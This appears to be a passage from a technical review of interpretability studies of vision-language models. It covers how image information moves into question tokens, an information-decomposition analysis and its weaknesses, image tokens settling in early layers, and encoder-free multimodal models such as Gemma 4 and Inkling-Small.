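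Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) found in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* that both routes exist and that the task affects which one a model uses. They paired images that give different answers to the same question. While the model processed the first image, they replaced the vectors of the question's tokens at every layer with those from a run on the second image. An answer that then matches the second image must come from the question's tokens, while one that still matches the first comes from the image tokens. The results below are for Qwen3-VL-4B on photographs. The last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a separate blocking experiment.

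| Task | Answer follows question's tokens (%) | Image to last position blocked | Image to question blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 3.3 | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relation between two objects | 91.4 | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Location of one object | 89.9 | +3.6 | −18.3 |

When the model names an object, it nearly always takes the answer directly from the image tokens, but blocking its direct access to them doesn't reduce its accuracy. The question's tokens evidently hold a usable copy of the answer. Salazar and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the photograph with random noise and inserting the question's token vectors from a normal run. The model still named 82 percent of the objects correctly. *What's in the Image?* (2024) reports a similar result for longer answers, since models could still describe an image when the tokens they generated had no direct access to it.

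A blocking experiment therefore shows whether a model can work without a route, but not whether it normally uses that route. The backup may also work better in some models than in others, because blocking the direct route did lower LLaVA 1.5's accuracy somewhat in Neo and colleagues' test.

The route can vary even within a task. Qwen3-VL-4B located objects using the image tokens when the images were simple coloured shapes instead of photographs. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the model relied more on the question's tokens to name objects. This may help explain why Zhang and colleagues saw so little direct flow from the image, because half of their question types list the possible answers.

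### Splitting the information into four parts

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, tried to measure how information about the answer shifts from image to text. At each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, they averaged the image tokens into one vector, $X_V$, and the question's tokens into another, $X_L$. They then divided what the two reveal about the answer, $Y$, into four parts:

$$I(X_V,X_L;Y)=R+U_V+U_L+S$$

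$R$ is information in both vectors, $U_V$ is only in the image vector, $U_L$ is only in the question vector, and $S$ is available only from the two combined. As an example of $S$, suppose $Y$ is whether two fair coin tosses match. One toss alone gives no information about $Y$, but the two together determine it.

To estimate these quantities, Wu and colleagues compressed the vectors and transformed them to follow bell curves, for which mutual information has a simple formula. They defined the shared part as the smaller of the two separate amounts and got the rest by subtraction:

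$$R=\min\{I(X_V;Y),\,I(X_L;Y)\}$$

$$U_V=I(X_V;Y)-R,\qquad U_L=I(X_L;Y)-R$$

$$S=I(X_V,X_L;Y)-R-U_V-U_L$$

The vision-only part was largest at layer 0 or 1 and then declined. The language-only part rose slightly, dipped around layer 13 and grew steeply from about layer 19. LLaVA-1.6-7B had very similar curves. The table gives the final-layer estimates for LLaVA-1.5-7B in bits.

| Question type | Shared | Vision only | Language only | Combined |
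|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a category | 7.74 | 5.31 | 15.40 | 3.54 |
| Choosing a spatial relation | 0.13 | 0.50 | 18.83 | 0.65 |
| Average of all six types | 1.55 | 1.40 | 18.05 | 1.28 |

About 82 percent of the information is language-only by the end. The combined part is nearly 6 percent by these averages, although the paper's abstract gives it as below 2 percent.

"Language-only" describes information found in the question's tokens, whatever its source. By the last layer, those tokens could have picked up information from the image many times, so the figure doesn't mean that LLaVA ignores the picture. Wu and colleagues interpret the late growth as a sign that the model has translated visual evidence into its language representations.

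Their own causal check gives this interpretation little support. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, they blocked attention from the question's tokens to the image at all 32 layers and predicted that the vision-only part, the combined part and the total would all increase. All three increased for only two of the six question types. The language-only part should shrink if it consists mainly of information that arrived through the blocked attention, but it grew by 7.7 percent for spatial relations and never fell by more than 3.3 percent. Wu and colleagues call this compensation, but it could also mean that the estimate mostly reflects the wording of the question.

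The estimates are also doubtful. An average total of 22 bits is enough to distinguish about 4 million equally likely outcomes, which is hard to establish from roughly 900 examples per question type. Under the stated rule for $R$, either $U_V$ or $U_L$ must be zero in any single calculation, yet both are positive for five of the six types. Wu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute values and rely on the shape of the curves. The blocking and replacement experiments are better evidence that image information moves into the question's tokens.

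### Image tokens settle early

If image tokens arrive in a form that already resembles text from the middle layers, the language model may have little left to do to them. Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, examined this in LLaVA, Qwen and InternVL models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured matrix-based entropy, intrinsic dimension and curvature, which is the average angle between the changes that two successive layers make to a token's vector:

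$$C_l=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\arccos\frac{v_l^{(i)}\cdot v_{l-1}^{(i)}}{\lVert v_l^{(i)}\rVert\,\lVert v_{l-1}^{(i)}\rVert},\qquad v_l^{(i)}=h_{l+1}^{(i)}-h_l^{(i)}$$

All three measures levelled off for image tokens after a short adjustment in the early layers, but kept changing throughout the network for text tokens.

Entropy and intrinsic dimension can stay the same even when the image vectors change, for example when a layer rotates them all in the same way. Ghosh and colleagues therefore also swapped vectors between layers. They paused the model at one layer, replaced the image tokens' vectors with those from an earlier layer, and ran the remaining layers. Captions kept almost exactly the same meaning, even when the two layers were far apart, and answers to questions rarely changed. Replacing the text tokens' vectors in the same way changed both captions and answers, and captions differed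 more from the originals as the gap between the layers grew.

High in the network, the text tokens have already taken much of what they need from the image, so a swap there might make little difference whatever the image tokens contained. Removing the image tokens altogether above a certain layer is a harder test, and here the task mattered:

- Multiple-choice questions with a one-token answer were the least affected.
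- Answers that had to match both the option's label and its text suffered more.
- Captions lost much of their meaning after an early cut and came close to the original only when the image tokens remained until the later layers.

A model can give a one-token answer using what the question's tokens have already collected from the image, but it needs new details from the image as it writes a caption. Upper layers therefore need access to the image tokens for longer outputs, even if they hardly need to process those tokens further. The comparison between tasks is rough because captions were scored by similarity of meaning and the other answers by exact match.

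Ghosh and colleagues also fine-tuned the cut models to imitate the originals. Captions of photographs recovered almost fully at most depths. Answers to chart questions recovered much less, particularly after early cuts, perhaps because these questions often depend on one exact number. Having the model write out its reasoning didn't make up for the missing image tokens, and after early cuts it gave fewer correct answers that way than when it answered directly.

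### Models without an image encoder

Image tokens might settle early because the encoder has already done most of the processing. Some newer models have no encoder. Gemma 4 12B, a 48-layer model from Google, turns each square of 48 by 48 pixels into an image token with a single linear map, and does much the same with 40-millisecond stretches of sound. Inkling-Small, a 42-layer model from Thinking Machines, uses a small four-layer network for images. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the early layers of these models do the encoder's job.

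A separate encoder processes an image without access to the accompanying text. Gemma places text before the image, so its image tokens could use the text from the first layer. Harwath and colleagues gave Gemma the same images with a matching caption, unrelated captions or no caption, and compared the image tokens using CKA. The similarity stayed close to 1 up to layer 12 and then dropped quickly.

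They then made the models behave as if they had encoders, by processing the text, picture and sound in separate runs up to a chosen layer. Only the layers above it received all three together. The models answered 1,142 multiple-choice questions that require both a picture and a sound recording. Accuracy stayed near its normal level (40.4 percent for Gemma, 43.8 percent for Inkling) when the inputs were joined at layer 12 or earlier. Joining them later reduced Gemma's accuracy to 25 percent, which is chance, and Inkling's to about 37 percent. Gemma's normal score is only 15 points above chance, so the test could miss a small benefit from earlier mixing.

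Inkling's result was surprising because the representations of its image and sound tokens hardly changed with context at most layers. But the tokens that mark the boundaries between text, image and sound changed sharply after layer 12. Harwath and colleagues suggest that Inkling stores most of its combined information in these boundary tokens, so comparing only image tokens would miss it.

The early layers come much closer to a dedicated encoder on some tasks than on others. Gemma's layer 10, the best of its first 12 on the image tests, averaged 58.4 across ten tasks, compared with 73.6 for the encoder SigLIP 2 and 70.1 for DINOv2. On satellite images it scored 83.2 percent, between SigLIP 2 (86.4) and DINOv2 (81.7). On pet breeds it scored 53.7 percent, far below SigLIP 2 (92.9) and DINOv2 (94.1).

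For speech, both models passed through stages similar to those in wav2vec 2.0. Gemma's vectors were most similar to the sound's frequency content at layer 3, to phones at layer 8 and to words at layer 9. Their similarity to the meaning of the whole sentence began to grow at layer 10. Harwath and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate Gemma's first 12 layers on audio. A network with about 7 percent as many parameters as those layers kept most of their performance on speech tests, so processing speech seems to need only a small part of these shared layers' capacity.
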